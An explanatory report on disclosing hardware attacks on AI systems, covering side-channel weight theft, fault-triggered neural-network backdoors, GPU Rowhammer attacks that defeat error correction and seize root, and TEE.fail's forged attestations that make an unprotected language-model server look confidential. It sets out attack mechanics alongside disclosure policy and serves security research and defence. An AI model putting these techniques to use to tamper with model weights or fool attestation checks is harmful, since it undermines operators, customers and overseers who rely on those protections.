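# Disclosing new hardware and software attacks on AI systems: why it is hard and how the security community handles it

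## Background: implementation attacks, attacker models and coordinated disclosure

An implementation attack exploits how a system is physically built and run, rather than a flaw in its abstract design. For example, a smart card running a mathematically sound cipher can still leak the secret key through variations in its power draw. Similarly, even if a neural network has no mathematical weakness, the chip, memory, driver or serving software it runs on may let an outsider read its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or change its answers.

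People who discover an attack on an AI system have to decide whom to tell, how long to wait and how much to publish. The custom in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after an agreed time. This custom developed around software bugs, which a single maker can usually patch. Attacks on AI hardware and the software around it often exploit flaws that have no patch and no single maker responsible for them, which causes much of the difficulty in disclosing these attacks.

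### Side channels and fault injection

A side channel is an unintended leak of information, for example through timing, power use or the size of network packets. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) used side channels to copy a small neural network. They ran the network on two ordinary microcontrollers and recorded physical traces such as power consumption. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight. An attacker who knows the input can guess the weight, predict the trace that the multiplication should leave, and keep the guess whose prediction best matches the measurements. The team identified the activation functions, the non-linear step that follows the multiplications, from timing, because different functions take different times to compute. They worked through the network one layer at a time and recovered the number of layers and neurons, the activation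 functions and the weights. They needed no training data, only some inputs and outputs. Once they knew the network, they could recover an input that somebody else had fed into it from a single measurement.

Fault injection means deliberately causing errors in a device to change its behaviour or learn its secrets. In a classifier, for example, the last step is the softmax function, which loops over the possible classes to turn raw scores into probabilities. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which a glitch in the clock signal made a processor exit that loop after the first class. Another team later did much the same on a more practical chip, making the network put every input in the first class.

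Attacks using lasers, glitches or electromagnetic pulses generally require somebody to be near the machine, but an ordinary program can carry out Rowhammer, a fault attack in which repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. According to research that Hommes and colleagues review, most models have at least one parameter whose corruption cuts accuracy by more than 90 per cent. Rowhammer has been used against models running on GPUs, the graphics processors that do much of the world's AI computation. A common defence is error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra memory bits to let hardware correct a small number of flipped bits and detect a few more.

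Both families of techniques predate their use on AI and came from research on smart cards and processors, where the aim was to extract cryptographic keys. One faulty RSA signature and one correct one were enough to break that scheme, and researchers went on to extract keys from the ciphers DES and AES. They later attacked trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. The earliest fault attack on a neural network in the overview by Hommes and colleagues dates from 2018, when a team used a laser to make an 8-bit microcontroller skip instructions. Attackers mostly inject faults into neural networks to cause wrong answers rather than to recover secrets, the usual aim in cryptography.

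Published research leans towards small devices. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Potluri and Koushanfar surveyed work from 2017 to 2023 on stealing models through hardware. About 64 per cent of it concerned hardware that executes one operation at a time, although parallel accelerators dominate the market. Parallelism makes attacks harder. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) explain in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that an accelerator often finishes an operation in a fixed number of cycles, which removes the timing differences found on a microcontroller, and that an outsider may see only aggregate features such as the size of memory allocations. They add that these coarse leaks can still be dangerous. A successful attack on a microcontroller is therefore a reason to examine a data-centre GPU, but only weak evidence that the same attack would work there.

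### Attacker models

An attacker model describes an attacker's access, capabilities, knowledge and goals. Engineers judge a device's security against this model and cannot say whether the device is secure without one.

Attackers differ in their access, knowledge and goals. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels of access in *SoK*, a survey of systems that combine several AI models. The weakest attacker is a remote user who can only send requests. Stronger attackers include someone with elevated control of the software, such as a system administrator, and someone who can read hardware metrics, typically a cloud customer whose programs run beside the victim's. The strongest attacker can physically touch the machine. In Potluri and Koushanfar's terms, a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, a white-box attacker knows the whole architecture and all the parameters,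 and a grey-box attacker has something in between. The attacker's goal may be to copy a model exactly, to approximate it, or to make it fail.

The table fills in the four parts for two attackers who matter a good deal to AI companies.

| | Tenant sharing a rented GPU | Data-centre insider with physical access |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Runs programs on the same chip as the victim, from a distance | Can open the server and reach its memory, wiring and power supply |
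| Ability | Reads timing and performance counters, competes for shared resources, may flip bits by Rowhammer | Probes the memory bus, removes memory modules, disturbs power or clock, measures emissions |
| Knowledge | Usually black-box; more if the victim runs a publicly available model | Knows the hardware, often the software configuration too |
| Goal | Learn the structure of a neighbour's model, or spoil its answers | Copy weights or read customers' data in spite of protections against the operator |

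The tenant needs an account, so a cloud provider that sells to strangers has to plan for this attacker. The insider, who needs a badge, is a more awkward case because a customer who pays for a TEE may expect it to withstand insiders, while the chip's maker may have promised less. The TEE.fail attack works from the insider's position.

Attacker models also go out of date. Measuring a chip's power consumption used to require a probe, but Lee and colleagues cite experiments that measured it remotely, through a software interface for power monitoring or, on rented reconfigurable chips, through a monitoring circuit next to the victim's. Attackers can also chain weaknesses. In an example that Banerjee and colleagues construct, a malicious prompt exploits a bug in a software library, the bug causes repeated memory access, and Rowhammer then alters the model's weights, so a remote user achieves the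 effect of a hardware attack. Hardware design sometimes reduces an attacker's access instead. When manufacturers stack memory in the same package as the processor, there is no exposed bus to probe, so some threat models for GPUs treat that memory as trusted.

### What a paper can disclose

A paper on an implementation attack may report a flaw in one product. A typical example is a driver that reads past the end of a buffer, and public vulnerability records list several such errors in AI frameworks and libraries. The maintainer fixes the code and users install the update.

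A paper may instead report a technique that works on many products. Rowhammer exploits electrical interference between neighbouring memory cells, which is a property of the memory rather than one company's mistake. Batina's method likewise concerned how microcontrollers compute in general. Batina and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public neural-network implementation with any protection against side channels, so they had no obvious single vendor to send a bug report to.

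The most unsettling papers introduce a new attacker model by showing that someone can do what designers had assumed nobody could do, or had not considered. In an attack demonstrated by Hommes and colleagues, an adversary plants a backdoor in a neural network, for instance through a compromised supplier, and the network behaves normally until a physical fault during its computation activates the backdoor. Detection tools typically look for a trigger in the input, but here the input is clean. The researchers triggered the backdoor with electromagnetic pulses and with voltage glitches, on a common microcontroller and standard image-recognition tasks. The attack exploited defenders' wrong assumption about where triggers can be, rather than a bug in the usual sense, since the chip responded to a pulse as chips normally do. The researchers found that existing detectors can adapt, but only with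 strong assumptions about what kind of fault to expect.

How a vendor can usefully respond to a report depends on which of these it contains. A product flaw needs a patch. A general technique needs mitigations from many firms, some of which may never have heard of the finder. For a new attacker model, the vendor must decide before anyone writes code whether the attack is within its scope, the set of attacks it takes responsibility for preventing or fixing. Real papers mix these categories. A paper that demonstrates Rowhammer on a particular GPU, as several did in 2025 and 2026, concerns both a product and a technique, and it also changes the estimate of what a tenant can do.

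### How coordinated disclosure works

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures since its founding in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. CERT/CC's terms for the participants are the standard ones. A finder discovers the flaw, and a reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor. The vendor makes or maintains the product, and a deployer must install the fix. A coordinator may act as an intermediary. According to *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, the participants repeatedly ask what they should do with what they know and who else needs to know it, until there is nothing left to do and nobody else who needs to know.

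Coordinated disclosure begins with a private report. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is the most detailed recent description of the vendor's side. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Under this guidance, vendors should publish a policy that explains where to send reports and what to include, such as a summary and a proof of concept (working code or steps that demonstrate the attack). They should also respond within a set time, for instance two to three business days. If a vendor is unreachable, the reporter can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which decides whether to take the case, tries to contact the vendor, and starts planning publication, typically for 45 days after its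 first contact attempt.

In triage, which comes next, the vendor's analysts try to reproduce the problem, judge its severity and rank it against everything else on their list. The vendor may then answer that the behaviour is not a vulnerability, or that it will not issue a fix. In either case, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software and hardware, treats the matter as an ordinary bug and publishes the technical details, together with its own assessment of the vendor's reasoning (Project Zero, 2019). This practice discourages careless refusals, but it is less obviously suited to a hardware attack that the vendor has declined to fix and that nobody else can fix.

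The parties observe an embargo, a period of agreed silence, from the report until publication. Its length may be fixed in advance or negotiable. CISA warns that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the flaw on their own, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. CERT/CC lists active exploitation as grounds for a reporter to end an embargo early, along with a vendor that fails to respond, acts in bad faith or denies that the vulnerability exists.

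During the embargo the vendor develops a fix, ideally a patch, or else a configuration change or another control that reduces the risk. It is good practice for the vendor to let the researcher test the fix, since first attempts can be incomplete, and to search the product for other errors of the same class. The vendor also obtains a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number that lets people track one vulnerability across products. Authorised organisations, many of them vendors, issue these numbers. In an accompanying advisory, the vendor tells customers what is wrong, how serious it is and what to do. A vendor can also fix the flaw without announcing it, but deployers are then far less likely to install the update.

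Researchers then publish the full account as a paper, a talk or an entry in a public bug tracker. Whether to release attack code with it is a separate and long-disputed decision. Project Zero releases proof-of-concept code. It argues that its examples usually cover one link in a longer exploit chain, leaving an attacker much work to do, and that defenders can use them to test fixes and detect attacks. CERT/CC continued to withhold such code when it reformed its policy in 2000, Government Technology reported at the time.

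### From full disclosure to the 90-day deadline

These rules grew out of a dispute between researchers and vendors. In the 1990s many researchers concluded that vendors ignored private reports, so they turned to full disclosure, publishing every detail at once so that customers could protect themselves and vendors had to act. Vendors objected that this helped attackers before any defence existed. Both complaints had merit, and the eventual compromise was to report privately to the vendor, with a time limit before publication.

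On 3 October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq, a mailing list for publishing and discussing flaws, that it would disclose every vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed. Luening's (2000) CNET article, *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches*, presented the announcement as pressure on software companies. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline, but allows earlier or later disclosure when attackers are already using the flaw or when the remedy requires a change to an established standard.

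International standards then codified the routine. ISO/IEC 29147 (current edition 2018) covers how a vendor receives vulnerability reports and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 (2019) covers how the vendor handles a vulnerability internally. CERT/CC adapted its own sequence of phases from ISO/IEC 30111, adding some to match what it had seen in practice.

Project Zero's 90 days became the customary disclosure deadline. Members of the team had previously spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the publication date, which they then understood as "coordinated" disclosure. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, so the team set a fixed deadline to change vendors' incentives. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported that the team added a 14-day grace period after controversially publishing unfixed flaws in Apple and Microsoft products.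 Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, adopted in 2021, gave vendors 90 days to ship a patch. If they did, users had another 30 days to install it before the team published the details.

By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities under a 90-day deadline, and 95 of them had become public without a patch, a fix rate of 95.5 per cent. One vendor's response time improved by 40 per cent over seven years. These are Project Zero's own figures, and the team acknowledges that some vendors prioritised its reports over others that had no deadline, so a graduate student reporting a GPU attack may not get the same treatment.

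Project Zero is now shortening its disclosure deadline. On 13 November 2026 it replaced its 90+30 policy with "Full 90", described in *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), under which it publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Users no longer get extra time to install a fix before publication, because attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Vendors persuaded the team to shorten the deadline in stages, since a sudden change would have exposed users while companies were still rebuilding their processes. Exceptions remain for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, for flaws that are already public and for vendors who ask for earlier publication.

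Three days later, Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For reports made from 1 January 2027, it cuts Anthropic's 90-day deadline to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for all others. The policy covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software; different rules apply to outsiders who find flaws in Anthropic's systems. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a vendor making progress may receive another 14 days, and the target for an actively exploited flaw is seven days. As of December 2026, 90 days is still the familiar deadline, but the team that made it familiar has set a date to stop using it.

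Hardware flaws have never fitted these deadlines well. Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in how processors execute instructions ahead of time, stayed under embargo for 216 days, the longest of the ten extensions Project Zero had listed by 2025. Project Zero still declined to write a separate rule for hardware because it considered timely mitigation difficult but feasible and thought deadlines had encouraged investment in it. Silvanovich keeps that position under the new policy, though it may allow rare exceptions, and urges all vendors to plan responses that do not depend on a patch.

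### The assumptions behind the process

Any disclosure deadline is based on four assumptions: the flaw has one owner, the owner can ship a fix, everyone agrees it is a flaw, and nobody else will find it in the meantime. Each of these is less likely to hold for AI hardware and software.

The most obvious problem is ownership, because a commercial chatbot's answers may depend on a chip designer, a memory manufacturer, a cloud operator, the maintainers of several software libraries and the company that trained the model. Even in conventional software, Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, described an "upstream patch gap", in which a component's supplier has a fix ready but the makers of products that contain the component have yet to pass it on to users. For AI, the difficulty starts earlier, when a researcher tries to report the flaw. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of systems for reporting AI flaws,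 Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe researchers who asked them where to send findings that affected several developers. The answer was often several places, each with a different form, because recipients do not pass reports on by default.

Many side channels and fault attacks are hard to fix because they exploit how electronics behave. For example, a circuit's power consumption depends on the data it processes. Lee and colleagues stress that such vulnerabilities are inherent in the hardware, rather than errors in a particular architecture, and that designers therefore cannot simply remove them. Designers can add countermeasures to the next generation of chips, but chips already in use may get only a partial mitigation or none. When the 90-day disclosure period ends and the attack is published, users may be no safer than they were on the first day. Anthropic allows for a similar problem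 in software by negotiating a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a specification.

Disagreement over what counts as a vulnerability follows from the word's definition. CERT/CC defines it as a condition that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. If a chip maker never promised that its chip would resist physical probing, a successful probe violates nothing the maker promised, even if customers assumed the chip was protected. Such disputes are uncommon with ordinary software, and Project Zero reports that it rarely disagrees with developers even about severity. AI has no comparable consensus. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that some accept only vulnerabilities and others only incidents that have already happened. They also found that Google's programme defines four categories of prompt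 attack but accepts reports on only three.

The last assumption, that a secret will keep for a few months, has weakened fastest. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* cites the security researcher Himanshu Anand, who says four premises of the 90-day window no longer hold, including the idea that the finder is probably alone. Anthropic says that as models improve, it is seeing more rediscovery, where someone else independently finds the same flaw. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a recent case. In 2026 the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and another firm, Wiz, found it independently. This evidence all concerns software, where a finder needs little more than the code and a capable model. A fault attack on a GPU requires the GPU, and sometimes a laboratory,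 so rediscovery may well be slower for hardware, though none of these sources gives a rate for it.

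## Flaws that cannot be patched: the GPU Rowhammer disclosures of 2025 and 2026

Between January 2025 and April 2026, a group at the University of Toronto reported to NVIDIA three Rowhammer attacks on its GPUs. NVIDIA had no patch for any of them, because the weakness is in the memory chips soldered onto the card. It could only advise customers on how to configure their machines, and the third attack defeated the main protection it had recommended after the first.

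### GPUHammer and the advice to turn on error correction

Researchers had studied Rowhammer since 2014, mostly on CPU memory. Workstation GPUs use GDDR memory instead, which is harder to hammer because it responds more slowly and refreshes more often. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) nevertheless demonstrated bit flips in the GDDR6 memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out.

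The researchers found only eight bit flips in the four memory banks they tested, but one was enough to ruin a model's accuracy. Neural networks often store each weight as a 16-bit number, part of which is an exponent that sets the number's scale. Flipping the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the rest of the calculation. A single flip of this kind reduced the accuracy of all five image-recognition models tested to below 1 per cent, in one case from about 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The attack assumes that attacker and victim take turns on the same card, as customers of a cloud provider may.

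Lin and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA on 15 January 2025 and also told the major cloud companies. NVIDIA confirmed it and recommended turning on ECC. The company issued a public notice on 9 July, according to IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, a mailing-list copy of a story in The Register. Lin and colleagues posted their paper on 10 July.

The advice was sound for this attack, because every flip was a lone bit in its block of memory, which ECC can correct. NVIDIA wrote in the notice that the researchers had shown that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). But ECC is off by default on these cards. Turning it on slows AI inference on an A6000 by up to 10 per cent and takes up 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes of memory.

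Lin and colleagues were more cautious about ECC than NVIDIA was. They wrote on their GPUHammer website that ECC did not fix the root cause, which would require redesigning GDDR6. They also warned that the ECC built into newer GPUs might fail against an attack that flipped several bits at once, as ECC on ordinary computer memory already had. The limits of error correction were therefore publicly known, at least in principle, when NVIDIA began recommending it.

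### From spoiled answers to a stolen machine

GPUHammer could damage a neighbour's model but gave the attacker no control over the computer. In early April 2026, three teams published attacks that took over the whole computer. All three corrupted the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory each program may use. Once attackers can rewrite their own entries in these tables, they can read and alter everyone else's data.

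Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used this access to copy secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and weights from a language model. They then obtained root, the highest level of privilege, on the host computer. GPUHammer needed a victim on the same card, but GPUBreach also threatens someone who has a GPU to themselves and runs one untrusted program on it. The other two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, worked only if the owner had left the IOMMU off. (The IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of the computer's main memory a device such as a GPU can reach.) GPUBreach worked with the IOMMU on, as Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) noted on 3 April.

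The Toronto team had reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid a $600 bounty for the attack, which gives the attacker root access. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice.

Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, also reported their attack to NVIDIA before submitting their paper, though they give no date. NVIDIA again suggested making sure that ECC was on. Hu and colleagues repeated this advice but called ECC a stopgap, because earlier work had already defeated it on other kinds of memory. The first study had one vulnerable card, whereas Hu and colleagues tested 25 GPUs and found that nearly all the A6000s among them were susceptible.

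According to the joint website of the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, *GPU Memory Exploits*, the two teams worked independently of each other, and GPUBreach was also concurrent and independent. Three groups reached the same kind of attack within nine months of GPUHammer's publication. Rediscovery can evidently be quick for hardware as well as software, at least once a paper has shown where to look. A long embargo on any one of these attacks would have withheld information that two other groups already had.

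### How GPUThor got past error correction

All the attacks so far failed when the owner turned on ECC. They produced too few bit flips for two to land close together, and ECC could repair the isolated ones. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) set out to produce many more flips.

GPU memory has a built-in defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours before bits flip. Attackers try to evade it by also accessing decoy rows. Earlier GPU attacks accessed each decoy about as often as the rows beside the victim, the row under attack, whereas GPUThor concentrates its accesses on the rows beside the victim. The researchers also worked out roughly when the defence acts and timed the accesses around it. Together, these changes made the hammering up to 6.6 times as intense and produced between 500 and 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks.

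The number of flipped bits determines whether the hardware can correct the error. Lin and colleagues infer that NVIDIA's scheme stores one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. In a standard code of this type, any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the stored pattern is one bit away from the correct one, and the hardware can restore it. After two flips, it may be equally far from several valid patterns, so the hardware can detect the error but not correct it. After three flips, it can be one bit away from a valid but incorrect pattern. The hardware then flips a fourth bit, reports a successful correction and leaves false data in memory.

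ECC therefore misses a triple flip. Double flips are also useful to an attacker, because the GPU does not stop as soon as it detects one. The attacker's program keeps running for about 10 milliseconds and can use the corrupted page table during that time.

Press reports have mixed up results that the researchers obtained under different conditions. The table separates them.

| Measurement in GPUThor | ECC | Test conditions | Result |
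|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flips per gigabyte | Off | A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 cards; four banks each, 24 hours per bank | 72,000 to 377,000 |
| Multiple flips within 16 bytes | Off | Same tests | 387 double, 2 triple |
| Time to gain privileged access | Off | Same four cards | 0.6 to 1.2 minutes (1.1 on the A6000) |
| Errors detected but not corrected | On | One A6000, four banks | 94, or about one an hour |
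| Errors silently miscorrected | On | Same test | 1 |
| Time to gain privileged access | On | One A6000, with no other tenant | About 4 days of preparation, then under 2 minutes |

The GPUHammer patterns took 21.9 hours to gain the same access on the A6000 with ECC off. The 1.1-minute figure is for a machine whose owner had not followed NVIDIA's advice to turn ECC on. With ECC on, the attacker needed four days to find suitable weak cells on that particular card.

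The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC on. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this only on the A6000 they owned, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three gave customers no way to turn ECC on. Several outlets also reported one crash every two hours. That figure came from the August version of the paper, which covered a single bank. When the team later tested four banks, they found roughly twice that rate.

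GPUThor is a proven threat to one generation of workstation cards, including those in the cloud, but only a possible threat to the hardware on which large companies train their models. The patterns that worked on those cards produced no flips on the newer workstation cards the team tried, or on an A30, a server GPU with stacked memory (HBM). According to CyberInsider (2026), NVIDIA also says that no flips appeared on tested cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e memory. Lin and colleagues argue that a triple flip would defeat the error correction on the A100, a widely used data-centre GPU, but they have not produced one there.

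### What the embargoes bought

The three Toronto disclosures had the following timetable, with the number of days since the report in brackets.

| | GPUHammer | GPUBreach | GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to NVIDIA | 15 January 2025 | 11 November 2025 | 29 April 2026 |
| NVIDIA's response to the public | Notice, 9 July 2025 (175) | Told the team it might update the 2025 notice | Notice, 21 August 2026 (114) |
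| Attack made public | 10 July 2025 (176) | 3 April 2026 (143) | 25 August 2026 (118) |
| Attack code | Released | Released by 27 April 2026 (at most 167) | Planned for 15 November 2026 (200) |

All three waits exceeded the customary 90 days. For GPUThor, NVIDIA asked the researchers to stay silent until 25 August, when it planned to publish a notice. The visible result of this 118-day wait was better guidance rather than a patch.

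NVIDIA's new guidance, which OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing capacity for research, summarised for its members, differed considerably from the 2025 advice. NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with the IOMMU and states that ECC alone is not a complete mitigation. It also advises operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review which users share a GPU, and choose data-centre products when they need higher assurance. Updating the GPU driver does not fully solve the problem.

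NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from the GPU to the host. The experiments suggest that it limits the route but does not fully block it, since turning it on removed most, but not all, of the opportunities for attack in the A6000 test. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for an attack, but the demonstrated route from these to root required the IOMMU to be off. The single silent error led to root even with the IOMMU on.

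An embargo also gives cloud companies time to act before attackers can read the paper. The Toronto team informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as the provider that had ECC turned off. A few companies like these control many GPUs, and each can change its settings centrally, which is probably the best reason for an embargo on a flaw that nobody can patch. The embargo helps everyone else less. OSG issued its warning on 25 August, the day the attack became public, and only then asked its members to list their GPU models and memory types. Nobody had assigned the attack a CVE number, so an operator who tracks problems that way could easily have missed it.

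Monitoring is worthwhile during the wait, since an attacker who has to hammer a card for four days may leave traces. An administrator can look for a sudden rise in corrected errors or for the GPU retiring damaged rows of memory, but neither signal is reliable. Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors largely stops after a few thousand, and that the GPU retires a row only after it detects an error, so a silent error does not trigger retirement.

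No embargo, however long, would have repaired the cards already in use. The Toronto team proposes stronger error correction, or memory that counts how often each row is activated and refreshes neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Both require new hardware. Owners also cannot replace the memory as they could on an ordinary server, because it is soldered to the card.

The team did not release its code with the paper. The Next Web reported that the code would stay private until 15 November, 82 days after the paper appeared and the opening day of the conference where the team was to present it. Those 82 days were the only head start that operators such as OSG's members got. It is unclear whether the code came out on the planned date or whether anyone has since used it in an attack. Withholding it offered only partial protection, because the paper explains the technique and the team had built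 its takeover on the GPUBreach code, which was already public.

### Who pays for the mitigation

The people who own or rent GPUs bear most of the cost of mitigating Rowhammer, whereas a software company that issues a patch bears most of the cost of writing it. Hu and colleagues cite slowdowns of 3 to 10 per cent from ECC, and many workloads will lose less than 10 per cent. If ECC does slow a fleet by 10 per cent, the operator needs about 11 per cent more GPUs to do the same work.

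On a rented card, the provider decides whether ECC is on, but the tenant suffers if somebody corrupts the tenant's model. Tenants can compare speed, memory and price, but they cannot easily see how well a card resists bit flips, so a provider has little commercial reason to accept the slowdown ECC causes. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out cards with ECC off by default. At the provider in the GPUThor study, customers could not get the mitigation even if they were willing to pay for it.

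Ending GPU sharing protects tenants from one another more reliably, but it costs more. Two customers who each need a GPU half of the time can share one, but if each must have a separate card, somebody pays for the idle hours. The Next Web points out that smaller cloud companies built their business on selling shared GPU time by the hour, and that isolating every tenant would raise already high prices. Ending sharing also would not protect a customer who runs malicious code on their own card.

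NVIDIA may have to bear some of the cost. A GPU marks itself as eligible for replacement after repeated uncorrectable errors in one bank, and the A6000 with ECC on reached that point within 18 hours of hammering. Lin and colleagues warn that dishonest owners could use this to claim free replacements. An attacker could also use crashes to keep a cloud provider's machine offline for about five and a half hours a day, given the crash rate observed on the A6000 and typical recovery times.

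Operators can face a similar choice over data leaks. GATEBLEED, an attack that researchers at North Carolina State University published in 2025, exploits a power-saving feature of Intel's AMX, a unit for multiplying matrices inside recent server processors. The processor switches off parts of the unit when they are idle, and the next multiplication takes measurably longer while they power back on. The researchers used these delays to tell, with 81 per cent accuracy, whether a particular example had been in a model's training data. Keeping the unit on all the time would remove the delay but leave less power for the rest of the chip, and running the model without the unit would slow the model down. Either way, the operator would constantly give up power or speed to prevent a leak that may never affect the operator's own data.

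### Did publication only help attackers?

A critic could reasonably ask what good it does to explain how to attack a chip that nobody can repair. The vulnerable cards will stay in use for years, and customers can only reduce their risk, not remove it. Each paper has also made the next attack easier, because GPUBreach built on GPUHammer and GPUThor reused the code from GPUBreach. Attackers can build on the published work in the same way.

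However, customers were relying on a defence that was weaker than they believed. TechRadar reported in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that NVIDIA had spent the past year recommending ECC against this class of attack. For 13 months, a careful operator could turn ECC on, accept the slowdown and conclude that the problem was solved. That operator might then have let strangers share a GPU or left the IOMMU off. Keeping the new attack secret would have left operators with this mistaken belief, and it would not have hidden the weakness from capable attackers, who had known since 2019 that Rowhammer could defeat ECC on ordinary memory.

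Private warnings had not been enough to correct NVIDIA's advice. NVIDIA responded to GPUBreach by saying that it might update its notice, and to GDDRHammer by recommending ECC again, although ECC did stop both attacks. It issued the new guidance after the Toronto team had shown that ECC could fail, and four days before the team was free to publish. The timing suggests that the publication date helped, though NVIDIA might have issued the guidance without one.

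This is a strong argument for telling customers that ECC can fail, on which cards, and what else they should do. It is a weaker argument for publishing the whole method, since NVIDIA could have given the same advice without revealing how to hammer the memory. The case for publishing the method depends more on its value to researchers. Lin and colleagues had shown flips on a single card and asked others to test more. Hu and colleagues improved the published technique and found that the problem affected nearly every A6000 they tried, which matters to anyone deciding whether to buy or share these cards. Working code helps researchers run such tests sooner, but it also saves attackers the most work. It therefore made sense for the Toronto team to release the code later than the paper, provided that operators used the extra weeks to change their settings.

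## Attacks that vendors rule out of scope: disclosing a new attacker model

NVIDIA had no patch for Rowhammer, but it accepted that the attacks were a security problem and advised customers on how to limit them. By contrast, Intel and AMD said in October 2025 that an attack on their server processors was out of scope because it required physical access to the machine. Researchers had used a home-made device costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the processors.

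Coordinated disclosure is poorly suited to attacks that a vendor rules out of scope, because the product may be doing everything the vendor promised. The researcher has found that the vendor assumed too weak an attacker, or that customers rely on the product against attackers the vendor had excluded. Someone more senior than an engineer has to decide whether the company should promise more, since correcting code cannot settle that question. A broader promise might also cover chips that the company has already sold and cannot change.

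### How a cheap device undermined confidential computing

Cloud companies use the term "confidential computing" for running a customer's work inside a TEE on a rented server. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory and provides attestation, a signed statement that a particular program is running inside a genuine TEE. The customer's software checks the signature before it sends any data, so anyone who steals the signing key can trick it into trusting an unprotected machine.

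*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises an attack of the same name that the team made public on 28 October 2025. They fitted a server with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, and recorded the encrypted data passing through it. The encryption on these servers is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can therefore recognise repeated values without being able to read them, and the team used these repetitions to work out secret keys. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a server's operator already has.

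The team extracted attestation keys from Intel machines rated "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level, which let them sign false statements on behalf of any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that they forged a statement with nonsensical measurements (the values that identify the software supposedly running) and it still passed at the highest level. On AMD's newest server chips, the team recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature to hide ciphertext from malicious software on the host, but the interposer reads the ciphertext from the wires.

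NVIDIA's GPUs have their own form of confidential computing, and the researchers undermined it without breaking into a GPU. They could present the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as if that GPU were in their own machine. Combined with a forged Intel attestation, this made an unprotected machine look like a protected one. They ran two applications on such a machine, one of them a front end for a language model. The attestations would have indicated to a customer of such a service that the operator could not read the prompts, when in fact it could.

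Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier. Both targeted Intel's SGX, an older TEE, on servers with DDR4 memory. According to Intel's own summary (Intel, 2025), WireTap came from the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers who later built TEE.fail, and it also only observes memory traffic. A separate team at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Their interposer interferes with memory addresses, which allowed them to read and write data inside the protected area. The Hacker News (2025) pointed out that TEE.fail was the first of these attacks to work on DDR5, the memory in current servers, and so the first to threaten the newest protections from Intel and AMD.

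### What happens after the vendor says no

The TEE.fail team notified the three chip makers at different times, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. The article gives only the month of each notification, so the table shows the waits as ranges.

| | Intel | NVIDIA | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month of the report, 2025 | April | June | August |
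| Days until publication on 28 October | 181 to 210 | 120 to 149 | 58 to 88 |
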